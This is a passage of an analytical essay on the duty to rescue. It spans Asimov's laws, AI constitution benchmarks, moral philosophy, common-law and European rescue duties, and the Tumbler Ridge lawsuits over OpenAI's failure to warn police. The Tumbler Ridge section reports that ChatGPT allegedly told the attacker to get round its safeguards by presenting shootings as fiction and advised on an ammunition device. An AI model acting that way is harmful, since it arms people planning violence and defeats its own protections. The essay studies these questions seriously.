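|---|---|---|---|
| ASIMOV Benchmark, normal | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 83.6% | 85.1% |
| ASIMOV Benchmark, adversarial | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.6% | 65.1% |
| Injury questions only, normal | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.7% | 87.6% |
| Injury questions only, normal | GPT-4 Turbo | 90.6% | 92.0% |
| SciFi-Benchmark, normal | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.4% | 91.0% |
| SciFi-Benchmark, adversarial | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 23.3% | 70.9% |

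The Three Laws did well for rules from a 1942 magazine story, but the results with and without a constitution aren't fully comparable. When a model had no constitution for an instruction to violate, the researchers asked it whether the instruction was undesirable. They acknowledge that this question is more ambiguous and puts the model at a disadvantage, especially in the adversarial test. On the injury questions, which are closest to the First Law's subject, the laws slightly helped one model and slightly hurt the other.

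The closest thing to a test of the inaction clause is a three-word constitution, "Do no harm", which scored 86.3% on the normal ASIMOV Benchmark, slightly higher than the Three Laws. But the comparison doesn't isolate the clause, because "Do no harm" also leaves out obedience and self-preservation, and a model may well read it as covering neglect. Sermanet and colleagues suggest that the short text's high score may reflect the underlying model more than the constitution.

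Kolář (2026), in *Emergent Alignment*, used the laws during training instead. Earlier research had found that training a model on a narrow bad behaviour, such as hacking code, can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. Kolář repeated this kind of training on a small model, Qwen3-4B, and added a "conscience" step. A frozen copy of the model judged whether each answer complied with the Three Laws. When an answer failed, the system generated a better one, and training pushed the model towards the better answer and away from the bad one. The total training loss was

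loss = task loss + 0.1 × alignment loss

so the ethical correction had a much smaller weight than the task itself.

A larger model then scored the trained model's answers to 24 harmless questions. Over five runs, the average was 91 with the conscience step and 85 without any alignment method. Four other alignment methods scored between 86 and 90. The conscience step clearly improved the scores, but the Three Laws may have contributed little to the gain. It made a negligible difference whether Kolář used the Three Laws, added the Zeroth Law, or asked what Jesus or a reasonable, law-abiding person would do.

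None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the inaction clause. The versions of the Three Laws in the table and in Kolář's experiment all include it, and Kolář's alternatives also require some care for others, since a reasonable person avoids negligence. A proper test would give the same model the First Law with and without the clause, and score harmful acts separately from harmful omissions.

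To test the general duty, researchers would also need to include dangers that the robot had no part in and see whether it acts unprompted. The chef who leaves the stove on and the school custodian in another question, who mops a hallway and leaves without putting up warning signs, both abandon dangers they created. A robot with only the smaller duty should get both questions right. A model that only vets instructions has nothing to reject when a child slips in the bath and nobody has told the robot to do anything.

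## How moral philosophers limit the duty to rescue

Most people think that a passer-by must pull a drowning child out of a pond but may then go home instead of looking for other people to save. It is hard to justify letting her stop there. If the child's need is a reason to help, the next person's need seems an equally good reason to keep helping, which is how Singer arrived at such a demanding duty.

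The usual objection is the demandingness objection, which holds that a moral principle is wrong if it requires too much of the people who follow it. In *Demandingness and Arguments from Presupposition*, Cullity (2009) distinguishes a complaint about breadth, that the principle applies at every moment and leaves no part of life free, from a complaint about depth, that obeying it would mean giving up much of one's own welfare.

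According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives*, a principle can seem too demanding merely because it forbids people to relax. The entry adds that non-consequentialists can face this objection too. For example, the British philosopher W. D. Ross recognised a duty to do good alongside separate duties not to kill, lie or break promises, and there is always more good to do.

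Some philosophers object that a duty to help others can demand too much. Murphy (2000), in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory*, dismisses this objection as little more than an affirmation of the status quo. People used to keeping most of their money will naturally find it excessive to give it away, but that doesn't show that they may keep it. A limit on the duty to rescue therefore needs a justification, and the limit can apply to robots only if that justification does too.

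### Extra weight for the rescuer's own interests

Scheffler (1982), in *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, proposed an "agent-centred prerogative", which is a permission to give one's own interests more weight than other people's. Suppose a person may count her interests *M* times as heavily as anyone else's. She may then do what she prefers, *P*, if the following holds for every alternative *A* with a better overall outcome:

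loss to others from *P* instead of *A* ≤ *M* × loss to her from *A* instead of *P*

For example, let *M* be 100, and let a woman choose between a concert and an evening's work at a food bank. She would lose 2 units of well-being by missing the concert, and the food bank's users would lose 50 if she went. She may go to the concert, because 50 is less than 100 times 2. If a child were drowning outside the hall, the loss to others might be 10,000 units, and she would have to miss the concert. Scheffler says the mathematical precision is artificial and he means only to show the rough shape of the permission.

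He also considers a simpler permission, under which people would have to produce the best outcomes half the time and could do whatever they liked the rest of the time. He rejects it because it would divide each person into "a perfect egoist and a perfect consequentialist" and put no moral restraint on the egoist.

Kagan objected that Scheffler's formula depends on how much others lose, but not on who causes the loss. Most people think nobody has to pay $10,000 to save a stranger's life. But if *M* is large enough to let someone keep the money, it also seems to let him kill his rich uncle to inherit $10,000.

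In an essay first published in 1992, Scheffler replied that the two choices don't require equal sacrifices. A man who refrains from murder forgoes $10,000, but he also avoids fear, shame and the risk of prison, so he may lose nothing overall. A psychopath might feel no shame, but Scheffler adds that a general practice of killing for profit would be catastrophic for everyone else. His simplest answer is to change the prerogative so that people may favour their own interests only if they don't harm others by doing so. He had once abandoned this version because it seemed to assume that harming is generally worse than allowing harm. He later decided that other reasons could support it, for example that people find bans on harming easier to learn and obey than duties to prevent harm.

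Kagan's objection doesn't apply to anyone who keeps a separate ban on injuring people, as Asimov did. Cullity's objection is more serious for a duty of rescue, because it concerns what happens when opportunities to help keep coming. Suppose £500 will save a life, giving it lowers a donor's well-being by 1 unit, and dying lowers the victim's by 10,000. If *M* is below 10,000, the donor must pay for one rescue after another until she is so poor that losing another £500 would harm her much more. If *M* is above 10,000, she may refuse even the first. *Give Till It Hurts?* concludes that Scheffler avoids the relentless demand "only by making beneficence implausibly weak".

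### Counting the cost of one rescue or of all of them

The donor's trouble comes from restarting the calculation each time. *The Moral Demands of Affluence*, Brand-Ballard's review of Cullity's 2004 book of the same name, explains Cullity's distinction between an iterative approach, which treats every threatened life as though it were the first, and an aggregative approach, which also counts what the rescuer has already given.

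The difference is large even when each rescue is cheap. Suppose a woman has £50,000 and each rescue costs 1 per cent of what she has left. After *n* rescues she has £50,000 × 0.99ⁿ.

| Rescue | Cost of this rescue | Money left | Share of the original sum gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | £500 | £49,500 | 1% |
| 10th | £457 | £45,219 | 9.6% |
| 69th | £252 | £24,992 | 50% |
| 230th | £50 | £4,955 | 90% |

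No single rescue looks excessive. The 69th takes the same proportion of her remaining money as the first, and about half as many pounds, yet it leaves her with less than half of what she started with. If she instead limits the total to a tenth of her original savings (an invented ceiling), she may stop after ten rescues, since the eleventh would bring the total to 10.5 per cent.

The obvious objection is that the eleventh person needs help as badly as the first. It is no answer to tell him that ten other people have already had some. Cullity takes this seriously, and spends the first half of his book defending the iterative approach before he argues against it. His argument starts from the reasons people have for helping one another:

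1. People have a duty to help others obtain many goods besides survival, at least when helping is easy. It can be wrong not to pass on a piece of information that would reunite someone with a dear friend. Goods such as friendship are also much of the reason why it benefits people to be alive.
2. A person's interest in something can't create a duty to help him get it if it would be wrong for him to have it. A cold man has an interest in a warm coat, but that doesn't create a duty to give him one that belongs to somebody else.
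3. It therefore can't be wrong for the people we rescue to pursue friendships and projects of their own.
4. If it isn't wrong for them, it isn't wrong for the rescuer either.
5. A duty that repeats until the rescuer has no room for these goods implies that pursuing them is wrong. It therefore contradicts the judgements from which it began.

On this view, a rescuer may stop when the total burden on her is so large that other people could have a duty to help her avoid it.

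Brand-Ballard thinks the second step goes too far, because an interest can still count even when other reasons outweigh it. If a man drops a bag of diamonds in a river and most of them are stolen, his interest in the few he owns is still a reason to help him. A drowning man's friendships may likewise be a reason to save him even if he ought to spend less time on them and more on famine relief, and letting him drown won't make anyone more generous. At most, Brand-Ballard says, a rescuer who can save only one person should choose the more altruistic one.

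Cullity partly answers Brand-Ballard's objection. Wanting to be comfortable isn't wrong in itself, but nobody has a duty to help a man break a serious promise merely because keeping it would be uncomfortable. This shows that an interest needn't be wicked to fail to create a duty to help. But the case differs from that of the drowning man, because helping someone break a promise contributes to the wrong itself, while pulling a man out of a river only leaves him free to misspend his time. I think the objection therefore survives. Cullity also concedes that his argument can't prove the ordinary judgements it starts from, so someone willing to give those up could still accept the extreme duty.

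But the arithmetic doesn't depend on Cullity's argument. Anyone who wants the duty to end well before rescuers are poor has to limit the total they must give, because a limit on each rescue still lets the total keep growing.

### When other people don't help

Murphy's own objection to a duty to do as much good as possible is that it unfairly makes people who obey it do the work of people who don't. He would limit each person's duty to what she would have to do if everybody did their part, which in Singer's example was a gift of £5.

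In *Fairness and Fair Shares*, Horton (2011) tests this limit on a case in which two children are drowning and two passers-by, Jane and John, could each easily save one, but John refuses. Murphy accepts that Jane has no duty to save the second child, even though it would require very little sacrifice. Horton calls this highly counter-intuitive, which seems right.

It would be unfair to make Jane suffer for John's failure, but leaving the child without help is also unfair. *Fair shares and others responsibilities* (2008), a blog post, points out that people left without help also suffer for others' moral failings, and much more seriously than the helpers would. Brand-Ballard reports a different objection from Cullity. When some people desert a joint effort, the rest can form a new group with the same aim and divide the remaining work fairly among themselves. Each remaining person's fair share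 then grows as more people desert, and it may grow until it no longer limits what that person must do.

Horton tries to keep what is plausible in Murphy's idea. Murphy doesn't think the extra burden is unfair in the standard sense, because the principle makes the same demand of everyone. Horton responds with the example of a prison warden who promises extra rations for a month's extra work, then demands a second month before he will hand them over. The warden is still unfair even if he treats every prisoner this way. But unfairness comes in degrees, so it needn't always justify refusing to do more. Jane must save the second child when a life is at stake and the extra sacrifice is tiny, but the unfairness may be a good enough reason to stop if doing other people's share would require a great sacrifice from her.

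Finley (2023), in *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, blames the people who don't help rather than the principle. If John leaves a child in the water, he wrongs both the child and Jane, who is left with his share of the work. Jane has a complaint against him, but it doesn't cancel her duty to the child.

Governments have had the same dispute. In 2013, a ship carrying about 500 migrants sank off the Italian island of Lampedusa, killing more than 300. Italy then launched a naval rescue programme, Mare Nostrum, which observers credit with saving about 200,000 people in a year. Because of the cost, Italy asked the rest of the EU for help. The EU replaced the programme with an operation that critics said concentrated on border control. On Finley's account, Italy could fairly complain about the other governments, but that complaint was no reason to leave people in the sea.

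Finley says that a rescuer's duty depends on her abilities, the scale of the need, the total sacrifice that she can reasonably be required to make, and the part of the work that she can expect others to do. "Expect" can mean either that others ought to do their part or that they will. If John ought to save a child but Jane can see that he won't, she can expect him to do it only in the first sense. His refusal leaves her with more rescuing to do but doesn't reduce his own responsibility. People therefore have to do more when others fail, at least when the extra sacrifice is small. Finley deliberately leaves open how much more they have to do.

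### Distance and choice

Many people would also limit the duty by distance. Kamm (2004), in *The new problem of distance in morality*, sets out the usual question of whether nearness alone gives people a stronger duty to help a stranger. Singer thinks it doesn't, but Kamm argues in a later book that it can.

*Singer vs Kamm on Distance*, a set of lecture notes, describes two cases that Kamm relies on. In both, a traveller in a foreign country can save a drowning child by putting $500 into a machine that sets off rescue equipment. In the first case she is walking past the pond, and in the second the pond is in a distant part of the country. Kamm thinks we have a stronger obligation in the first case. She tentatively suggests that this has to do with the prerogative to favour one's own life. People who use this prerogative may acquire a duty to look after things connected with them, including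 the area around them.

In experiments published in 2013, the psychologists Nagel and Waldmann found that people felt slightly more obliged to help a nearby child, but the cause seemed to be how directly they learned of the child's suffering. When the researchers kept this the same, distance made no difference. The result removes the main evidence Kamm offered that distance matters morally, though it doesn't prove that distance is irrelevant, since ordinary judgements may be mistaken. Hartford, a philosopher who writes about refugees, makes the practical objection that if nearness strengthens a person's claim to be helped, the largest duties fall on the nearest countries, even if others are better able to help, and refugees have to make dangerous journeys to get close enough.

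In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), the German philosopher Immanuel Kant treated helping others as an imperfect duty. People must make others' happiness one of their aims, but they have some choice about when, how and whom to help. They have no such choice about keeping a promise to repay £20 on Friday.

Latitude in how to fulfil a duty to help is attractive because it lets someone work at a homeless shelter without also having to dig wells. But Finley notes that the distinction between duties with and without latitude isn't fundamental, since a duty that allows a choice of methods becomes an ordinary one when only one method remains. For example, a passer-by alone with a drowning child can't refuse to help on the grounds that she prefers to help the homeless.

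Latitude also doesn't settle how much a person must do in total. Kant said that people needn't give so much that they come to need help themselves, but that is a very high limit. He also said that latitude lets people limit one duty by another, such as love of their neighbours by love of their parents, but doesn't let them make exceptions to a duty whenever they like.

Cullity considers a similar idea about joint projects, such as education, scientific research and care for the environment. The idea is that people should also work together to make good individual lives possible, so the duty to join other projects must be imperfect. Cullity replies that this only adds another worthy project to the list, which doesn't help a person who already has too many causes to support.

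### Which limits apply to a robot

Scheffler, Murphy, Cullity, Kamm and Kant were writing about people, so applying their limits on the duty to rescue to a machine is an inference. This inference also assumes that the robot has no welfare or projects of its own. If robots turned out to have either, they could make the same complaints as people.

On that assumption, only part of the demandingness objection still applies. *Rethinking Demandingness* describes a burdensome action as one that has a significant cost to the agent, and nothing the robot does is burdensome in this sense, so the depth of the duty is no longer a problem. Its breadth still is, because a robot that must always be rescuing someone has no time for other work, such as ironing. But the people with a reason to complain about that are the ones who want the work done.

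Scheffler's formula gives the same result. If the robot loses nothing by choosing the better alternative, the right-hand side, *M* × 0, is zero however large *M* is. The robot must do whatever has the best outcome, even if the improvement is tiny. Scheffler noticed that some people might have no project except to bring about the best state of affairs, and he saw no reason to stop them. He treats this as optional, but it becomes a duty for a robot with no interests. Kamm's argument about distance also fails, because a robot that has no use for the prerogative can't acquire the duty she attaches to it.

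The permission that Scheffler rejected suits a robot better than the one he proposed. A robot could divide its time between rescue and housework without damaging its integrity, and the ban on injuring people would still apply during the housework. The division would have to apply only to harm that the robot goes out to look for, because it would be absurd for a robot to let a child drown in the bath during its housework hours.

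The owner's interests can provide some of the grounds for limiting rescue that the robot itself lacks. If each rescue takes 1 per cent of the robot's remaining working time, its owner will have lost half of its help after 69 rescues, and she can object to the total just as a human rescuer could. If Cullity is right that her projects are permissible, the robot may spend time on them. But a robot also makes rescue less demanding for its owner. A woman who would have to give up an evening to help a stranger may only have to leave her kitchen untidy if she sends her robot, so she could owe more rescues before the burden on her became excessive.

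Keeping a robot at home may also do more good. Sidgwick, whom Scheffler quotes, argued that people are usually better at providing for their own happiness than for other people's because they know their own needs. A household robot likewise knows things that a robot from across town doesn't, such as which stair a frail man trips on. Sidgwick's other argument, that people work best when self-interest moves them, has no obvious equivalent for a robot. And the argument from knowledge doesn't justify keeping a robot at home when it could do more good elsewhere.

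Some limits depend on the people around the rescuer, and these are more likely to apply to robots too. The clearest is consent. Cullity holds that respecting people includes recognizing their entitlement to decline help, even help they need. The entitlement belongs to the person in danger, so it shouldn't matter whether the rescuer is a person or a machine. A technician at Hyper Base who understood the radiation and told the robots to leave him alone would have a claim against rescue, but Asimov's clause makes no exception for it. Whether a robot may ever overrule him is a question about paternalism. Consent wouldn't reduce the robot's duty to starving refugees, though, because they want the food.

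Other people's responsibilities are a weaker limit. A robot with no interests can't complain that it is doing more than its share, though its owner can. People may also do less if they know a robot will always make up the difference. The philosopher L. J. Cohen raised this worry about human helpers, and Finley discusses it. It seems worse for a machine whose response everyone can predict. But letting a child drown to discourage lazy parents would be monstrous. The robot should save her, and her parents should be held responsible afterwards. A robot has a reason to hold back only when someone else is actually going to act, such as a lifeguard already in the water.

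The last limit is authority, meaning the right to use whatever the rescue requires. As with Cullity's coat, a stranger's cold doesn't by itself entitle a robot to give away the coat its owner is wearing, or her savings. Authority matters more for a household robot than for a human volunteer because the robot's time belongs to its owner. If it went to work in a factory for famine relief, it would be giving away its owner's property without asking.

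Kant gives people latitude in choosing whom to help, and authority also helps explain how this could apply to robots. A robot has no favourite cause, so its owner, its maker or a public body would have to choose which distant people it helps. They would still have their own duties, and an owner who refused to lend her robot to save a neighbour's child would be in much the same position as John. In an emergency, the robot shouldn't have to wait for permission to borrow a rope. Outside emergencies, people could reasonably decide whom it helps, but Asimov's First Law doesn't allow this.

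## How the law limits the duty to prevent harm, and the dispute over chatbots

English and American judges start from a much weaker duty to prevent harm than any of these philosophers do. Under the common law, the judge-made rules that England passed on to most of its former colonies, a person usually has no legal duty to rescue a stranger, however easy the rescue would be.

### The no-rescue rule and its exceptions

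In *Buch v. Amory Manufacturing* (1898), New Hampshire's highest court imagined a man beside a railway who sees a two-year-old on the track and could safely lift the child clear. If he does nothing, the judges wrote, people may justly call him "a ruthless savage and a moral monster", but he owes no damages and has committed no crime. Thirty years later, in *Osterlind v. Hill*, a Massachusetts court applied the same rule to a real death. A man had rented a canoe to a drunk customer, who capsized and clung to the hull for about half an hour, shouting for help. The owner allegedly heard and ignored him. The court held that the owner had no duty to respond.

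The usual defence of the rule is that nobody can say where a wider duty would stop. Thomas Macaulay, the British historian who drafted a criminal code for India in the 1830s, imagined a surgeon in Calcutta who is the only person in the country able to perform a certain operation. A patient in Meerut, hundreds of miles away, will die if the surgeon refuses to travel there. Macaulay didn't think refusing made the surgeon a murderer, and he couldn't find a clear line between the surgeon and a rich man who lets a beggar starve. He proposed to punish people for an omission only when it already broke some other legal duty.

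The common law does recognise such duties, some of which come from relationships. Parents must protect their children, and railways, hotels, schools and employers must take reasonable care of passengers, guests, pupils and staff who get into danger. A modern court would probably say that the canoe owner owed his customer the same care.

The law also requires people to deal with dangers they have created, even by accident. In *R v Miller* (1983), a squatter in an English house fell asleep with a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smouldering, and went back to sleep in another room. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, upheld his conviction for arson. He hadn't meant to start the fire, but he had left it burning when he could have called for help. Calvin's robot would have the same duty once it had let go of the weight.

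Finally, anyone who takes charge of a person in danger must use reasonable care. In *Zelenko v. Gimbel Bros.* (1935), a woman fell ill in a New York department store, and the staff moved her to a private room and left her there for six hours without medical help. The store had no duty to help her at first, but by taking her away from the other shoppers, it removed the chance that one of them would call an ambulance. The same reasoning could apply to the child whose father left the bathroom because the robot was there.

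A rule this weak may not lead to many deaths. In *Rescue Without Law* (2006), the American law professor David Hyman searched for documented cases of people in the United States refusing an easy rescue. He found only one or two a year, compared with hundreds of rescues, many of them dangerous. Unrecorded refusals must be more common than recorded ones, but most people evidently don't need a law to help a drowning child. A robot has no impulse to help unless somebody builds it in, so the common law's reason for leaving rescue to conscience doesn't apply to machines.

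### Easy-rescue laws in France, Germany and Vermont

Much of continental Europe, along with a few American states, makes it an offence to refuse an easy rescue.

| Law | When a person must help | What excuses them | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, Penal Code, article 223-6 | Someone is in peril, and the person could help directly or call for help | Risk to themselves or others | Five years in prison and a €75,000 fine, or seven years and €100,000 if the victim is under 15 |
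| Germany, Criminal Code, section 323c | An accident, public danger or emergency makes help necessary | Considerable danger to themselves, a conflict with other important duties, or anything else that makes helping too much to expect | One year in prison, or a fine |
| Vermont, Duty to Aid the Endangered Act (1967) | They know that someone is exposed to grave physical harm | Danger to themselves, a conflict with important duties to others, or the fact that others are already helping | A $100 fine |

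All three laws would apply to the man beside the railway track. None would require him to work for famine relief, because each covers an emergency that a person knows about and can help with at little risk. The German and Vermont laws also make an exception for some of a helper's other duties, so a nurse needn't leave her ward to help at a road accident. The same exception would excuse a robot that was nursing a patient, but probably not one that was doing the ironing.

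In France and Germany the duty extends to crimes that other people are about to commit. The French article punishes anyone who could prevent a serious crime or a physical attack on someone by acting at once, without risk, and deliberately doesn't. Section 138 of the German code covers certain planned crimes, including murder. A person who credibly learns of the plan while there is still time to stop it must tell the authorities or the intended victim, and can go to prison for up to five years for keeping quiet. Hearing only dark fantasies doesn't count as learning of a plan, and this is the difficulty AI companies face with their users.

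### Therapists, police and governments

Courts have put stronger duties on people and institutions with special knowledge or power. The best-known American example is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) describes how Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a university hospital, told his therapists that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. They decided he needed to be confined and told the campus police. The police questioned him, found him rational and let him go after he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her.

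Her parents sued, and California's Supreme Court ruled that a therapist who determines, or by professional standards should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the foreseeable victim. The court held that this duty overrides confidentiality, writing, "The protective privilege ends where the public peril begins." California later put the duty into a statute that lets therapists meet it by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police. According to Lior, 29 states now require therapists to warn or protect, 17 allow but do not require them to disclose threats, and four have neither rule.

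The duty becomes much weaker when nobody can tell who the victim will be. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a young offender had said he would kill a child in his neighbourhood if released, but had not named one. The county released him to his mother, and within a day he killed a boy. The same court held that the county had no duty to warn, partly because warning every parent nearby would have done little good.

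Therapists objected to *Tarasoff* because patients who fear being reported may stop talking about violence. A 2014 study by the economist Griffin Edwards provides some evidence for this worry. Edwards compared states that adopted duty-to-warn laws at different times, and estimated that a mandatory duty raised homicides by about 5 per cent. Dangerous patients may have said less, or therapists may have avoided treating them. But many other things affect state murder rates, so a single comparison can't settle the matter.

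The leading European test for the police comes from *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998). A London teacher became obsessed with a teenage pupil, Ahmet Osman. He changed his own surname to Osman, and the police suspected him of vandalising the family's home. He eventually shot the boy and killed his father. The European Court of Human Rights held that the authorities must act if they know, or ought to know, of "a real and immediate risk to the life of an identified individual" from a criminal. They need only take reasonable steps within their powers. The court wanted to avoid an impossible burden on the police, because people are unpredictable and the police face many other demands. It found that the police hadn't breached the duty, because they didn't have enough reason at any decisive stage to see that the family's lives were at real and immediate risk.

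That outcome shows how hard the test is for victims to meet. A series of alarming signs that looks conclusive after a killing can still be too weak to meet the test beforehand.

The International Court of Justice ruled on a state's duty to prevent genocide in *Bosnia and Herzegovina v. Serbia and Montenegro* (2007). The case concerned the massacre at Srebrenica in July 1995, in which Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslim men and boys. The court found that Serbia had neither committed the genocide nor been complicit in it, but had broken its separate duty to prevent it. Under the Genocide Convention, that duty begins as soon as a state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk of genocide. The state must then use all means reasonably available to it. How much it must do depends on its influence over the people likely to commit the genocide, and Serbia had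 a great deal of influence because of its close ties to the Bosnian Serb leadership.

A state doesn't have to succeed in preventing the harm, but it can't defend itself by proving that its best efforts would have failed, partly because several states acting together might have succeeded where one could not. The court still awarded Bosnia no money for Serbia's failure to prevent the massacre, because nobody had shown with enough certainty that Serbian efforts would have averted it.

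Under Asimov's clause, whether a robot has done its duty depends on what happens to people, whereas under the Bosnia judgment a state's duty depends on what it tried to do. The Bosnia standard removes the conflict in the case of the two drowning swimmers, because a robot that swims straight to one man and saves him has made every effort it could, even though the other drowns. A duty of effort also fits Finley's view that a rescuer's duty depends on her abilities, since a state with influence over the killers must do more than a distant one with none.

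### The Tumbler Ridge case

A shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, has raised the question of whether AI companies owe a duty like the therapists'. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in the town. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) summarises press reports that she had described scenarios involving gun violence, and that employees debated whether to alert the police. OpenAI banned the account but told nobody outside the company, and she then opened a second one.

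On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before killing herself. Dozens of others were injured.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, explained the decision in a 26 February letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI. After the automated system flagged the account, human reviewers banned it and considered referring it to the police, but they didn't find the "credible and imminent planning" that a referral then required. The company discovered the second account only after the attacker's name became public.

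OpenAI had by then loosened its criteria for referrals. Under the revised criteria, a conversation can justify a referral if there may be a risk of imminent violence, even if the user doesn't discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts help to assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement had helped to revise the criteria "several months ago", so the change probably began before the shooting. OpenAI made further promises afterwards.

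O'Leary said that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered it today. This admission is important, but it doesn't show that the reviewers misapplied the old rule. Because OpenAI has changed its mind about which warning signs matter, it has a good reason to review the accounts it had already considered and not referred. O'Leary doesn't mention such a review in her letter. She did promise direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds that OpenAI's automated systems use.

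The old threshold was close to the *Osman* test, which also requires an immediate risk. The new threshold still uses the word "imminent" but needs much less evidence of a plan. Nearly eight months passed between the ban and the shooting, so either the danger seemed more urgent in June than it turned out to be, or the company now uses "imminent" more loosely.

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Families of the victims filed seven lawsuits in federal court in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters. *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (Chiang, 2026) reports that staff and students from the school filed thirty more in September. British Columbia's government then filed its own. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) quotes the province's claim that "One telephone call to the RCMP [Canada's federal police] could have prevented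 the tragedy." The province also alleges that OpenAI's reviewers recommended a referral and that its leaders refused. No court has tested either allegation.

OpenAI has asked for dismissal on two grounds. First, it argues that the cases belong in British Columbia because they involve local policing, mental-health treatment, gun regulation and schools, as Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*. Second, it argues that the law didn't require it to alert the police, and that it has no "special duty to warn" like that of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens a readily identifiable person. This second argument became public on 7 December 2026, after a ruling on the secrecy of the chat logs, according to Bot Mutiny.

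In that 3 December ruling, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request to keep the conversations sealed. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that she allowed only narrow redactions, such as practical guidance on making weapons, and ordered the release of court documents on 8 December. She hasn't decided whether OpenAI had a duty to warn.

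On the known facts, the plaintiffs will find it hard to rely on *Tarasoff*. A therapist examines and treats a patient, whereas OpenAI provides a product to hundreds of millions of people, most of whom its staff never meet. Nobody has yet shown that Van Rootselaar named a victim in June 2025. If she didn't, OpenAI can compare the case to *Thompson*, where the child was also unnamed. The plaintiffs can reply that people at a particular school are easier to protect than all the children in a neighbourhood, but only if the conversations pointed to a school.

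The province also argues that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe and "assumed the risk" by staying silent. This argument resembles the rule about rescues already begun, since the company had set up a team to find dangerous users and the team found one. But the store in *Zelenko* left the sick woman worse off by taking her away from other help. The students at Tumbler Ridge didn't know about OpenAI's reviewers, so it is hard to see how they could have relied on them.

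ChatGPT's own answers may matter more. *Mother Jones* reported that the chatbot told Van Rootselaar how to get round its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fiction, and later advised her on improving an ammunition device she had 3D-printed. If a court finds that this happened and contributed to the attack, OpenAI looks less like a bystander and more like the squatter who left his mattress burning. The families have also accused the company of aiding and abetting the attacker, a claim that concerns its actions as well as its failure to act.

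OpenAI says the plaintiffs have quoted the conversations selectively. It says ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, and that her use fell by over 90 per cent after she complained about its newer, safer answers. These figures support OpenAI's case, but they don't show what ChatGPT told her when it didn't refuse. The refusals also help the plaintiffs on one point, because each was a sign that something was wrong.

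OpenAI might still be liable if the cases were heard in Canada. In *Childs v. Desormeaux* (2006), the Supreme Court of Canada held that the hosts of a private party owed no duty to a road user whom a drunk guest had injured. But the court distinguished such hosts from people who invite others into a risk they control, and from businesses with implied responsibilities to the public, such as bars. A judge would have to decide whether a chatbot company is more like the hosts or the bar. *Smith v. Jones* (1999) also weakens the argument that a warning requires a named victim. The court allowed a psychiatrist to break legal confidentiality because an accused man had described plans to kill prostitutes in one district of Vancouver. It accepted a threat to an identifiable group as sufficient, though it was deciding whether the psychiatrist could speak, not whether he had to.

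Similar claims are reaching other courts. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in a case about the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI says it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. Lior discusses a suit against Google by the father of Jonathan Gavalas, who killed himself after what the complaint describes as a romantic relationship with its Gemini chatbot. The complaint alleges that Google's systems flagged his account 38 times in five weeks but no one restricted it.

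### The case for a duty to warn

The best argument for a duty is that the company may be the only one who knows about the danger. Van Rootselaar's teachers and neighbours couldn't read her conversations, but OpenAI's reviewers could, and they were worried enough to ban her. A phone call would have taken a few minutes. If it is right to require a stranger to call an ambulance for someone lying in the road, as easy-rescue laws do, it seems odd that a company with a trained safety team is allowed to stay silent about a credible threat to kill.

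Lior adds that warning should be easier to justify for AI companies than for therapists, because companies owe their users weaker duties of confidentiality. The argument is slightly uncomfortable because it uses poor privacy protection as a reason to allow less privacy. It also depends on what the law requires now, not on what users expect, and many people tell a chatbot things they wouldn't tell a doctor. Her stronger point is that a duty to warn would let courts ask the familiar question of whether people at the company acted reasonably, without first deciding whether a chatbot is a defective product.

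A call to the police is less certain to have saved anyone at Tumbler Ridge than the province's lawsuit suggests. In *Tarasoff* the therapists did call the police, who let Poddar go. Canadian officers might have removed weapons or arranged treatment, or they might have interviewed a teenager who said she was writing fiction and taken no further action. As in the Bosnia case, a company could breach a duty to try even if nobody could prove that trying would have worked. That lack of proof matters more in an ordinary negligence suit, because the families have to show that the failure caused their loss.

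### Privacy, false reports and surveillance

Opponents first argue that violence is hard to predict. Even trained therapists struggle to tell which patients will become violent, and a moderator knows a user only through text. People write about killing in novels, games and history essays, or when they are angry. Among hundreds of millions of users, even a fairly accurate filter would flag many more harmless people than future murderers. A mistaken report can bring armed officers to a frightened teenager's home, and some users in crisis might stop asking for help if they thought a conversation could bring the police.

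A duty would also affect people whom no one ever reports. If a company is liable for threats it *should* have noticed, its safest policy is to scan every conversation and send anything doubtful to the police. Lior warns that governments could then collect and misuse the information. In the United States, requiring companies to search conversations might also violate the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches by the state. If a company is liable only when someone there knows about a threat, it may be tempted to stop looking. Lior expects courts to reject deliberate blindness as a defense, but a company could reduce its monitoring gradually and blame the cost.

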